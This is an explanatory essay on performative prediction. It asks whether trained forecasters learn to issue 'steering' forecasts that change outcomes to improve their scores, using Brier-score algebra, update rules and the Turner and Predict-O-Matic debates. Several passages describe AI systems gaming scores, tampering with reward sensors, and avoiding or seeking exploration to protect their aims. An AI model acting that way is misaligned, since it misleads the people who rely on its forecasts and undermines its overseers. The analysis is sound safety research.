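# Exploration and whether trained predictors discover that they can influence outcomes

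## How forecasts change outcomes and how trained predictors learn

A forecast can change the event it describes. If a newspaper warns that a bank will fail, some depositors withdraw their money, and enough withdrawals can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. Machine-learning researchers call such a forecast performative, a term that *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought into the field. The word comes from the philosophy of language, which uses it for statements such as "I apologize" that perform an act rather than describe one.

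An outcome-scored predictor is an AI system that its developers train or select by comparing its forecasts with what then happened. It can improve its score by forecasting more accurately or, if people act on its forecasts, by issuing a forecast that makes the event easier to predict. A steering forecast is one that scores better because issuing it changes the outcome. Researchers disagree about whether training would lead a predictor to produce steering forecasts, and much of the disagreement concerns exploration, meaning how widely a learner tries outputs that it does not already favour.

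Forecasts about people often influence the outcomes they predict. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank's lending model that rates an applicant as high risk. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the payments harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. Similarly, a model that predicts a high risk of death can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Forecasts can also prevent the outcomes they predict. When a hospital's model flags a discharged patient as likely to return, the hospital arranges follow-up care, and the patient stays well. A forecast that a road is clear sends drivers onto it, congesting it.

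### The Brier score and its two parts

The Brier score is a common way to score probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. If p is the forecast probability, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the loss is (p − Y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 80% has a loss of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

Now suppose the event's true probability is q. The loss is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so on average:

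expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last step adds and subtracts q². The first term, (p − q)², measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and it is zero when p = q. The second term, q(1 − q), is the variance of the event. It is 0.25 when q is 50%, 0.09 when q is 90% and about 0.01 when q is 99%. As long as the forecast doesn't change q, p affects only the first term, so the forecaster does best by reporting q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

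*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that proper scoring rules in general, like the Brier score, split into one part for the forecast's error and another for the event's unpredictability. For the logarithmic score, the second part is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Language models learn to predict text by minimising the negative of the logarithmic score.

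The guarantee of honesty depends on an assumption that most work on scoring leaves unspoken. John McCarthy, writing on the subject in 1956, did state it: neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Without that assumption, the event's probability depends on the forecast. Write it as q = f(p), where f describes how the world responds. The expected loss becomes:

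L(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The forecast now appears in both terms. A predictor facing an even chance loses 0.25 on average, however good it is. If announcing 90% would push the chance to 90%, the predictor can cut its average loss to 0.09 by doing so, with no gain in skill. Pushing the chance to 10% and announcing 10% would give the same loss, because an event with a 10% chance has the same variance as one with a 90% chance. A steering predictor in this sense needs no stake in whether the bank survives, because it gains from making either outcome more certain.

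Boeken and colleagues give an example from traffic in which jams are hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. If a forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam on Route A, every driver takes Route B. The forecaster scores well for an accurate forecast there and is not penalized for the false one, because nobody drives Route A to test it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, separate the two ways of scoring well by comparing a forecast's loss under present conditions with its loss after the world has responded. With q₀ for the event's present probability, and ℓ(p, q) for the expected loss of forecast p when the event has probability q, their identity reads:

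ℓ(p, f(p)) = ℓ(p, q₀) + [ℓ(p, f(p)) − ℓ(p, q₀)]

They call reducing the first part "learning" and reducing the bracketed part "steering." They note that the identity is a tautology, but it is useful because it shows that a developer, who measures the total after deployment, cannot determine from it how much of a good score came from each part.

### Fixed points and performatively optimal forecasts

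When a forecast affects the event it predicts, an accurate forecast may not exist. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts could not exist, because any forecast with enough authority would set off activity that invalidated it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, answered him by looking for a forecast that would come true even after it was published.

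Such a forecast is a fixed point: it equals the true probability of the event once the forecaster has issued it, so that f(p) = p. Simon's argument that one exists uses a square graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal, and each place where it does is a fixed point. If the line has breaks, a fixed point may not exist. For example, suppose a government imposes social distancing exactly when the forecast chance of an epidemic exceeds one half. If distancing always prevents the epidemic, and the epidemic always happens without it, then every forecast is wrong.

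A performatively optimal forecast is the one with the best expected score when its effect on the outcome counts, which here means the p that minimizes L(p). It need not be a fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) includes a response curve for a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Calculating L(p) along this curve shows that the Brier loss is lowest at a forecast of 100%, where the true probability of a run is about 95%, so the newspaper's predictor would score best by overstating the probability of a run.

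Work on performative prediction usually concerns models that make many forecasts. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the first model's deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that its own deployment produces. Under a strictly proper score, a single probability forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

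### Three ways of learning

How training adjusts a predictor partly determines which of these forecasts it ends up making. Most of what follows uses three update rules. In each, α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

Supervised learning compares the model's forecast p(x) for a question x with the recorded outcome y, and changes the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the loss:

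θ ← θ − α ∇(p(x) − y)²

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in θ that increases the quantity after it fastest. The calculation holds the outcome y constant even if the forecast caused it, so it measures how the loss would change if the forecast alone changed.

A simplified case shows what this leaves out. Let the forecast itself be the only parameter. The update then moves p by −2α(p − y), and since y averages f(p), the average step is −2α(p − f(p)). That step is zero only at a fixed point. The full slope of the loss, with influence included, is:

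L′(p) = 2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p) f′(p)

Here f′(p) measures how strongly the event responds to a small change in the forecast. The supervised step contains the first piece but drops the second, which rewards steering. In the newspaper example, small supervised steps move a forecast that starts below 60% towards 10%, and one that starts above 60% towards 90%. The starting point determines which value the forecast moves towards, regardless of how certain each value makes the event. However, where the event responds too steeply, the forecast can jump back and forth without settling.

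A policy-gradient learner works from samples. The model holds a policy, written π, which gives a probability to every output it might produce. Training draws an output a, observes a reward r, and applies a rule whose simplest form is called REINFORCE:

θ ← θ + α r ∇ log π(a | x)

The rule raises the probability of the model's output in proportion to the reward for that output. Most implementations first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that outputs with below-average rewards become less likely. For a forecaster, the reward can be the negative of the Brier loss.

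The reward r comes after the event, which follows the forecast, so r already reflects any effect the forecast had on the event. Suppose the model sometimes forecasts a 60% chance of a run and sometimes a 95% chance for the same kind of bank, and the higher forecast usually starts a run. The 95% forecasts then receive higher rewards on average and become more common. This can happen without anyone calculating how depositors react, and without the model representing why the higher forecasts are rewarded more.

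A value-based learner instead keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward follows from taking action a in situation s. The standard rule is Q-learning, which lecture slides from Georgia Tech set out in this form:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. A forecaster that answers one question and stops has no next situation, so the bracket shrinks to r − Q(x, p). The estimate becomes a running average of the scores that forecast p has received on question x, which reflect any influence the forecast had on the outcome. The learner favors the forecast with the highest estimate. The basic version of the method stores each estimate separately, and an update changes only the entry for the action taken, so a forecast the learner has never tried keeps its initial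 value. If a neural network computes the estimates, an update also shifts the values of similar forecasts, in ways that are harder to predict.

Whether training encourages a predictor to steer outcomes depends on whether it uses a gradient that treats the outcome as given or a reward that includes the output's effect on the outcome. In an appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld and colleagues explain that, under suitable conditions, gradient steps on observed outcomes lead to fixed points, while a policy gradient optimizes for the performatively optimal forecast. A Q-function would also identify the performatively optimal forecast if the learner updated it on randomly sampled predictions. Random sampling matters because it ensures that the learner eventually tries every region of possible forecasts, and training does not always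 sample that broadly.

### Exploration and where it comes from

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated retraining can usually find a stable point quickly when the world responds smoothly, but that reaching the optimal point generally takes far more work because the search "requires exploring the entire distribution map". The distribution map is the counterpart of f for whole models, and it assigns to each model the data that would result from deploying it. A developer can check that a model is stable using data from that model's deployment alone, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every other candidate model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

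For this reason Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. Once the bank forecaster has settled at 10%, runs occur in about one case in ten, so the forecast looks accurate, and nothing in the record shows that a forecast of 100% would have scored better. Each outcome is enough to calculate what any other forecast would have scored on that same outcome. But another forecast might have led to a different outcome, and the only direct way to find out is to issue it.

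Exploration means trying outputs other than those the learner currently rates best or produces most often. A value-based learner that always picks the option with the highest estimated value does not explore, as noted in the Georgia Tech slides, so designers usually make it choose at random some of the time. A policy-gradient learner typically learns on-policy, from outputs sampled from the current version of its own policy. Each sampled attempt at a training task is called a rollout. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) classifies Q-learning as off-policy because it can learn about its preferred actions from behaviour that some other rule generated.

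With on-policy sampling, a policy explores only through its own randomness. According to *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of OpenAI's teaching material on reinforcement learning, the amount of randomness depends on the initial conditions and the training procedure. The policy typically becomes less random as updates push it to exploit rewards it has already found, and it may get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby solutions but worse than a more distant one.

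One common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many outputs. It usually adds β H(π) to the quantity that training maximises, where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the policy and β sets the bonus's weight. The entropy is zero if the model always gives the same output and greatest if it gives all outputs equal probability.

Initial conditions matter especially for language models, because pretraining on large amounts of text and any later fine-tuning give them a prior. The prior is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible outputs before reinforcement learning starts. Early rollouts are sampled from the prior, so an output with almost no prior probability may never appear in training, whatever reward it would have earned.

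This matters for steering only if the predictor has a lever, meaning any route in a training episode by which its output can change the outcome that determines its score. The newspaper's predictor has one because depositors read the forecast while the bank could still either fail or survive. A model that answers questions about last year's bank failures has no lever, so its best forecast is the accurate one. If a lever exists and some steering forecast would lower L(p), the predictor has an incentive to steer in principle. The remaining question is when that incentive leads it to steer.

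## The case that learners reinforce only what they sample

The sampling argument holds that a learner can reinforce only behaviour it has produced in training, so a steering forecast cannot become common until it appears in a rollout. An incentive to steer can therefore exist throughout training without changing the model. For example, a forecaster that always announces a 60% chance of a bank run never receives a score for 95%, so no update can favour the higher forecast, however well it would have scored.

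Someone who accepts this argument can agree that steering outcomes would improve a predictor's score. The argument is that to predict what a model will learn, a developer needs to know both which outputs would score well and which ones the model is likely to try.

### Reward as an update to whatever produced it

Much of the argument comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to maximize a numerical reward, which Turner thinks misleads people about the trained model. Reward enters training only through the update, which changes the model's parameters so that the computations behind a rewarded action become more likely in similar situations. This update doesn't require the model to represent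 reward or want it. Turner later limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient learners, which adjust a policy directly from sampled rewards and don't plan with a model of their environment.

Turner illustrates this with a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the network was computing at the time, such as a rule for grabbing objects that look like trash. If the AI later learned that the button causes these updates, it could press the button itself, which would make it more inclined to press it again. Turner sees no reason why knowing this would lead it to press the button, because its training has strengthened computations about trash and none about obtaining updates.

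Turner argued in 2022 that expecting an early agent to happen to think "putting this away will lead to reward", and to have that thought strengthened, needs as much explanation as expecting it to start putting trash away in order to see a blue wall. Nobody expects the latter, even if the agent works in a room with blue walls.

Another objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that pursue that aim. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward. Similarly, when forecasts cannot affect outcomes, a model that reports its honest estimate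 and one that looks for the best score give the same answers and receive the same updates. When forecasts can affect outcomes, the two models would score differently if the score-seeking one actually issued a forecast that steered the outcome.

Turner's other example is a drug on the far side of the world. Value iteration, a textbook method, keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly updates each entry using the values of the situations that can follow. If the drug is rewarding enough, its value eventually reaches every entry, and the best policy from anywhere is to travel to the drug. Methods of this kind provably reach an optimal policy, but for agents that learn from experience, the proof requires trying every action in every situation, which would soon kill any real agent. People learn from what they have done, and most never travel to the drug.

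One commenter on the essay objected that some people do travel abroad for easier access to drugs. Such a traveller may know about the drug only from other people. The sampling argument is weakest where a learner can learn from a description what it would otherwise have to learn by trying.

The sampling argument depends only on Turner's account of the update, in which a well-scoring steering forecast becomes more common once the model sometimes issues it. It does not depend on his stronger conclusion about what agents want. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. A forecaster can steer outcomes without this preference. For example, a model that always announces 95% for banks with nervous depositors steers them whether or not it represents its score.

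### How often steering has to appear

The size of this effect is easiest to see in a policy with only two possible outputs, a steering forecast and an honest one. A softmax policy, the usual kind, gives the steering forecast probability ε = e^θ / (1 + e^θ), where θ is an adjustable number, and gives the honest forecast probability 1 − ε. Let r_S and r_H be the average rewards for steering and honesty, and let Δ = r_S − r_H be the advantage of steering.

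Under REINFORCE, sampling the steering forecast changes θ by α r_S (1 − ε) on average, and sampling the honest one changes it by −α r_H ε. Weighting each change by how often it happens gives:

average change in θ = α[ε(1 − ε) r_S − (1 − ε) ε r_H] = α ε(1 − ε)Δ

Training reinforces steering in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability. If two forecasts would score equally well, but the model issues one once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in 100, the rarer forecast gets about a hundredth as much reinforcement.

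A small probability also responds weakly to a change in θ, moving by only about ε times as much. When ε is small, it therefore grows by about α ε² Δ per update. Solving that equation gives the approximate number of updates before steering becomes common:

updates needed ≈ 1 / (α ε Δ)

In the earlier case, announcing 90% cuts the average Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.09, so Δ is 0.16. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a lever in every episode, a model that starts out steering 1% of the time needs about 6,250 updates, and one that starts at 0.01% needs about 625,000.

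Most forecasting questions give the predictor no lever, so steering samples are rarer still. Suppose a fraction λ of training episodes offers a lever, and the model steers with probability ε when it has one. Each episode then contains a steering sample with probability λε, and the chance of at least one in N independent episodes is:

1 − (1 − λε)^N

The table shows the results for 100,000 episodes when 1% of them, or about 1,000, offer a lever.

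| Probability of steering when a lever exists | Expected steering samples | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 63% |
| 1% | 10 | over 99.9% |

At the lowest probability, the model most likely never produces a steering sample during the run, so the incentive has no effect. At the highest, it almost certainly produces one. The formula assumes ε is fixed, but in practice ε may rise as the model learns related behaviour or fall as its outputs become less varied. In a language model, ε is the total probability of all texts that would steer the outcome, so it can be much larger than the probability of any one of them.

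One sample does not teach a model to steer. In the two-output example, the event follows the steering forecast nine times in ten, giving a loss of 0.01. When the event doesn't happen, the loss is 0.81, far worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25. If that happens on the first steering attempt, the update makes steering less likely. On average, with the typical reward as a baseline, each steering sample raises the odds of steering by only about 1.6%. Ten samples would take a model from steering 1% of the time to about 1.2%, and going from 0.01% to 1% would take nearly 300. A larger learning rate would shorten the process, but a run that almost certainly contains a steering sample can still end before the model learns to steer.

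Commenters on Turner's essay disagreed about whether training pushes a model towards behaviour it has not shown. Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, notices that its behaviour affects the reward, and considers trying to increase it. Even if the agent concluded that this was a bad idea, Dai thought training would favour a slight change that made it conclude the idea was good. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had helped shape the essay, replied that if the agent never explores in that direction, there is no gradient towards it. Matthew Gray, who comments as Vaniver, was surprised by this and thought the gradient obviously pointed towards caring more about reward.

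The calculation above shows how both could be right. The average change, α ε(1 − ε)Δ, is positive whenever ε is above zero, so a gradient towards steering exists, as Gray thought. But a training run only estimates that average from sampled outputs, and if none of them steer, the estimate contains no information about r_S, as Pope argued. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, explained Pope's reply in much the same way, saying that the gradient would push towards reward-seeking given unlimited exploration, which no training run has. He added that getting "enough" exploration is about half the point of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

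### Untried actions and value estimates

Value-based learners can have the same problem, but the random choices that designers usually build in work well when there are few actions. Suppose a forecaster can announce any whole percentage from 0 to 100 and chooses at random in 10% of episodes. On average, it tries each of the 101 forecasts at least once per 1,010 episodes. Its chance of trying any particular forecast at least once is about 63% over 1,000 episodes with a lever and above 99.9% over 10,000. If announcing 95% starts a run, the forecaster will probably discover this.

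Random exploration is impractical for text. A model that writes 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10^94 different sequences, almost all of them nonsense. It has practically no chance of randomly producing a text that would persuade depositors to withdraw their money. It would write such a text only if its policy already gave such texts some probability.

However, a learner can sometimes estimate the value of an output it has never tried. Sourbut acknowledged in his comment that training can strengthen an untried action as a side effect of generalization. Suppose a forecaster's announcements of 50%, 60% and 70% move the event's probability to 55%, 65% and 75%, giving average losses of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.19. A neural network fitted to these results may estimate that announcing 80%, which the learner has never done, would give an even lower loss. The learner chooses the forecast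 with the best estimate, so it announces 80% and receives a real score for a forecast that random choice might not have produced for a long time.

Extrapolating to steering requires a trend in the data that leads there. If depositors ignore every forecast below 90% and the learner has tried only those forecasts, its data don't show what would happen above 90%, and a network has no particular reason to estimate a high value there. Extrapolation can also go wrong. A learner that overestimates the value of an untried forecast will issue it and get a corrective score, but one that underestimates the value may never try it.

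Planning weakens the sampling argument further. Sourbut doubted that simple sample-based reinforcement learning would be the first approach to reach very capable AI, and pointed to DeepMind's game-playing systems, which look ahead using a model of the game. A forecaster with a good model of depositors could work out that announcing a 95% chance of a bank run would start one, without ever having made such an announcement. Whether it then made the announcement would depend on what it was built to maximize. If it maximized its expected score, it would not need to have first sampled a forecast that influenced the outcome.

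### The Predict-O-Matic debate

The forecasting version of the argument grew out of *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story by Abram Demski about a powerful prediction machine. The characters argue over whether the machine will start choosing self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician among them points out that its training always moves its outputs closer to what happened, whereas reinforcement learning would change them in whatever way earned more reward.

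John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would not look for self-fulfilling prophecies by default. A learning algorithm treats information about itself like any other information in its data, and it has no special awareness that the next forecast will be its own. Maxwell compared it with a stock analyst who thinks that a company's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realizes that the column could lead investors to sell, which would make the forecast false, and looks for a forecast that would remain true once people had read it. Maxwell considers this search an additional procedure that ordinary prediction does not include. He offered $100 to the first commenter who could clearly explain what might still go wrong.

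Lukas Finnveden objected that training doesn't depend on how the machine thinks about itself. If a model happened to produce forecasts that made themselves true, training would favour it for its good scores. So "in the limit of search and exploration", he expected training to find fixed points whenever forecasts could affect the outcomes that determined their scores. Finnveden was imagining a machine that forecasts real events and learns from what happens, whereas Maxwell had in mind training on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, which no forecast can change. Maxwell said that Finnveden's version sounded more like reinforcement learning, and eventually conceded that he had been thinking of supervised learning. Finnveden agreed that a machine trained only on data it could not affect, and then frozen, probably would not seek fixed points.

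A developer could end up in Finnveden's situation unintentionally because, as he pointed out, someone who ignores the effect of forecasts on the world may believe that training on tomorrow's news is ordinary supervised learning. But his conclusion needs qualifying, because supervised updates do not reward steering, and a reward-based learner with unlimited exploration would seek the performatively optimal forecast, which need not be a fixed point. The sampling argument also applies, since Finnveden's phrase assumes the limit of exploration and actual training stops well short of it.

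Evan Hubinger disputed a different part of Maxwell's case. He argued that training favours simple models, and that a model that has to predict its own forecasts would be simpler if it made and predicted them with the same machinery. Such a model would identify with its own forecasts in a way that Maxwell had thought required special code. This affects how easily a model could notice its influence, but it doesn't show that noticing would earn a reward.

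Forecasts can also drift towards a self-fulfilling prophecy when the predictor isn't rewarded for steering outcomes. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy described a predictor that announces either A or B by sampling from its current beliefs. If it announces A, then A happens 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. If it announces B, then B always happens. The predictor assumes that its announcements make no difference and estimates how often each outcome occurs. If it announces B with frequency f, then B happens with frequency f + 0.01(1 − f), which is higher than f until f reaches 1. The estimate therefore rises gradually until the predictor always announces B.

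Kosoy's result concerns the long run, which can take a very large number of rounds to reach. If the predictor gives equal weight to all past rounds, halving how often it still announces A takes about 2^100 times as many rounds as it has already seen. A predictor that gives more weight to recent rounds would do so much sooner. In either case, the predictor moves towards the only forecast that agrees with its own consequences, and no update favours B for being more certain. The sampling argument therefore applies to learning to influence outcomes because doing so scores better, not to all influence on outcomes.

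Demski gave a more realistic example, in which a person repeatedly asks a machine what they will do next and often does what it predicts. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its forecasts strengthen them. He also noted that a machine able to anticipate this process might go straight to its endpoint, doing much of the search within a single calculation.

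In his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), Maxwell described several ways that could happen. A forecaster might build a story about the future and revise it until it seemed plausible. If the story includes a highly accurate predictor, a version in which that predictor is wrong looks implausible, so the forecaster changes the prediction or the later events until they match. Beam search, which extends many candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, could have a similar effect by discarding stories in which the prediction fails. Maxwell later said he was not sure that revision would always lead to a fixed point, although he still thought a good search would tend to find one. As a precaution, he suggested asking for forecasts that assume nobody will act on them.

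These procedures explore by comparing candidate forecasts internally, without issuing them in training, so the sampling argument does not rule out their reaching a self-fulfilling forecast. But they look for a forecast that is consistent with its own effects, and a bank forecaster that used them could settle on any of several such fixed points. It would also need some reason to compare these by expected score before it would prefer the one that made the outcome most certain.

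### Avoiding samples on purpose

An agent that understands its training could also refuse to try certain things in order to protect its current aims. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had doubted that incomplete exploration would teach an agent to care about the task instead of the reward, unless the two matched perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes replied, in the comments on Turner's essay, that if reward and task completion go together in the first examples, the agent might come to want either or both. If it comes to want task completion, and later becomes capable enough to understand its situation, it might avoid circumstances in which it could get one without the other, just as Byrnes avoids highly addictive drugs.

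Turner discussed a similar case in which an agent has learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1 and now finds a blueberry worth 100. If the agent expects the blueberry to change what it wants, it may leave the blueberry alone. Jacob Cannell called this bizarre, since an agent that can predict the effects of future updates can also predict the reward and, other things being equal, would go for the blueberry. Turner answered that he expected reward to be a secondary value, and that people recognized vices as self-strengthening habits long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain.

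In another story from the comments, which Turner edited and endorsed, an agent earns a reward of 1 for human approval and 0 otherwise. Honest behaviour usually wins approval, so training first strengthens honesty. When the agent later realizes that tricking people would also earn approval, it avoids any action close to trickery so that training won't strengthen that habit. Daniel Filan doubted this because training in a complicated environment should also reward trying new things, which would push the agent towards the best-scoring behaviour in situations it knows how to reach. Turner thought the agent would eventually learn to explore only where it did not expect harm to its values, much as people can be curious about mathematics without being curious about a life of crime.

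To deliberately avoid steering outcomes, a forecaster would have to recognize that it is in training, identify which forecasts change outcomes, and put accuracy ahead of its score. It would have to do all this before training taught it to steer. Finnveden found avoidance plausible where reward and task differ only in extreme cases, but less so where an agent can almost always do slightly better by attending to reward. If forecasts constantly have small effects on outcomes, random variation will sometimes shift a forecast in the direction that scores better, and training updates could reinforce those shifts without any decision by the model.

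The same understanding could also lead a model to seek high scores. If training keeps or discards whole policies, a model that wants to preserve its aims does best by scoring as well as it can, including by steering. Avoiding steering makes more sense if each update strengthens the particular motives behind a rewarded action. Deliberate avoidance therefore doesn't give much reason to expect steering samples to stay rare, since a model that wants to preserve its aims could either steer or avoid steering.

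### What Turner later revised

In 2022 Turner mentioned that starting from a pretrained language model would change the initial computations in ways he had not analysed. In 2025 he added a note to his answer about the blue room, saying he had not understood that pretraining could make thoughts about reward available early in reinforcement learning. He wrote that training on human ratings might well reinforce such thoughts. He still considered the question empirical.

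This drops the assumption that such thoughts start out too rare to matter. Training can still strengthen only what it samples, and the formulas are the same, but ε may start much higher. In the earlier example, raising ε from 0.01% to 1% increased the chance of at least one steering sample from about 9.5% to over 99.9%. A model that has read about bank runs, scoring rules and self-fulfilling prophecies could in principle suggest a steering forecast in its first rollout, just as a traveller can seek out a drug after hearing about it.

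The revision also weakens the comparison with blue walls, because pretraining can give a model the idea that answers are scored and some score better than others, whereas wall colour has no similar connection to what training rewards. Turner had already allowed in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward repeatedly but each task's particular skills only occasionally. This is close to the opposing argument from meta-learning, the learning of general strategies across many tasks.

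A model that thinks about reward will steer outcomes only if it also has a way to influence them, recognizes it, and issues a forecast that uses it. Each requirement makes a steering sample less likely. If reward-directed thoughts are common at the start of training, Turner's broader claim that trained agents will not care mainly about reward does not follow from the sampling argument. The claim would have to rest on which motives training strengthens most, out of the many compatible with high scores. To apply the sampling argument to a pretrained forecaster, a developer would need to measure how often the model issues steering forecasts before reinforcement learning begins.

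## The case that incentives predict what training will produce

Opponents of the sampling argument expect a trained predictor to do roughly what scores best in training. They accept that each update works on sampled outputs, but expect this limit to matter less as models become more capable and training runs grow longer. A developer who takes this view works out which behaviour would score best and predicts that training will produce it. Nobody can list in advance the outputs a training run will sample, but a developer knows how the score works and often knows who will read the model's forecasts.

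### What the best-scoring policy would do

An optimal-policy analysis takes the score as given, traces the causal paths from the agent's output to that score, and determines what the policy with the highest expected score would do. A causal influence diagram shows these paths using arrows from causes to effects. It has a node for each decision, one for the quantity the agent maximizes (its utility), and others for the remaining relevant variables. An arrow into a decision represents information available to the agent when it decides.

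For the bank forecaster, arrows run from the forecast to the depositors' withdrawals, from the withdrawals to whether the bank fails, and from there to the score. Another arrow runs directly from the forecast to the score, because the score compares the forecast with that outcome.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent's decision can affect its utility by way of a particular variable. If X is the variable, U the utility and c what the agent has observed, the test is whether, under every optimal policy:

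E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c]

U(X_d) is the utility the agent would get if X responded as though the agent had made some other decision, d, while everything else followed from its actual decision. Suppose the forecaster's best option is to announce 90%, which raises the chance of a run to 90% and gives an average loss of 0.09. If depositors instead behaved as they would after a forecast of 50%, the chance would stay at 50% and the same 90% forecast would lose 0.41 on average. The two losses differ, so the forecaster has an incentive to control what depositors do.

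Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. If a forecaster answers questions about last year's bank failures, no arrow leads from its forecast to any bank, so the analysis rules out an incentive to steer the outcome, however capable the forecaster is.

An earlier definition of incentives included any variable that the agent would benefit from controlling. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticizes it for including variables the agent cannot influence, which overstates the incentives that shape its behaviour. For example, a bank forecaster might score better if it could set interest rates, but that gives it no reason to act differently if its forecasts don't affect those rates.

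The same method can help identify a remedy. If an algorithm chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks, the posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the user would make with their original opinions, so that the algorithm would gain no reward by changing those opinions.

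A diagram can show that an incentive is absent, but a path in it shows only that one is possible, since depositors might read a forecast and ignore it. Diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and their accuracy depends on the analyst's knowledge of the causal relationships. To find out whether steering improves a predictor's score, and by how much, a developer needs to know the response curve f.

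### From incentives to behaviour

Researchers have applied this method most thoroughly to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward.

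One of their examples is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also stand on two special squares that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. The highest-scoring policy is to set both rewards to +1 and push every object into the goal area.

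A forecaster that starts a bank run leaves its scoring process intact, so it isn't tampering in this sense. But the run meets both conditions for an instrumental goal, because the forecast can cause it and it improves the forecaster's score.

This analysis assumes that the agent can freely choose its actions and acts in the environment that determines its rewards. In the paper's terms, it concerns "solely" outer alignment, meaning whether the training objective rewards the intended behaviour, not whether the trained model pursues that objective. The authors expect instrumental goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, and they leave open whether acting on them requires advanced causal reasoning.

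Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to bridge this gap in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They consider an agent that has to learn what produces its reward. Its experience fits equally well with reward depending on the state of the world its designers care about and with reward depending on whatever reaches the sensor that reports it. An agent that understands the value of information would run an experiment to find out which, such as putting a different number in front of the camera that reads its reward. Once it learned that reward depends on what reaches the sensor, it would try to control the sensor.

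The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, plans rationally under uncertainty, and has no strong initial bias towards the intended hypothesis. It also assumes that the agent has some way to intervene and that experimenting has little downside. Such an agent explores deliberately. A forecaster like this could announce an extreme probability for one small bank to see how depositors react, so its developers could not count on steering being rare in its samples. The sampling argument is about learners that can't explore this way, and whether training turns them into planners is part of the dispute.

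### The best-scoring forecast is rarely honest

Suppose a forecaster does find the best-scoring forecast. For the Brier score, the slope of the loss, L′(p), is zero at any best forecast strictly between 0 and 1. Rearranging that condition gives:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

The left side is the forecast's error, which equals the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. A fixed point has no error, so it can be the best forecast only if it is exactly 50% or if small changes to the forecast there don't affect the event's probability.

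For example, suppose an event has a 60% chance when the forecast is 60%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the chance. The only honest forecast is 60%, with an average loss of 0.24. The best-scoring forecast is 65%, which raises the true chance to 61.25% and cuts the loss to about 0.2388. This incentive to exaggerate is very small, so under the sampling argument it would take a long time to shape a model.

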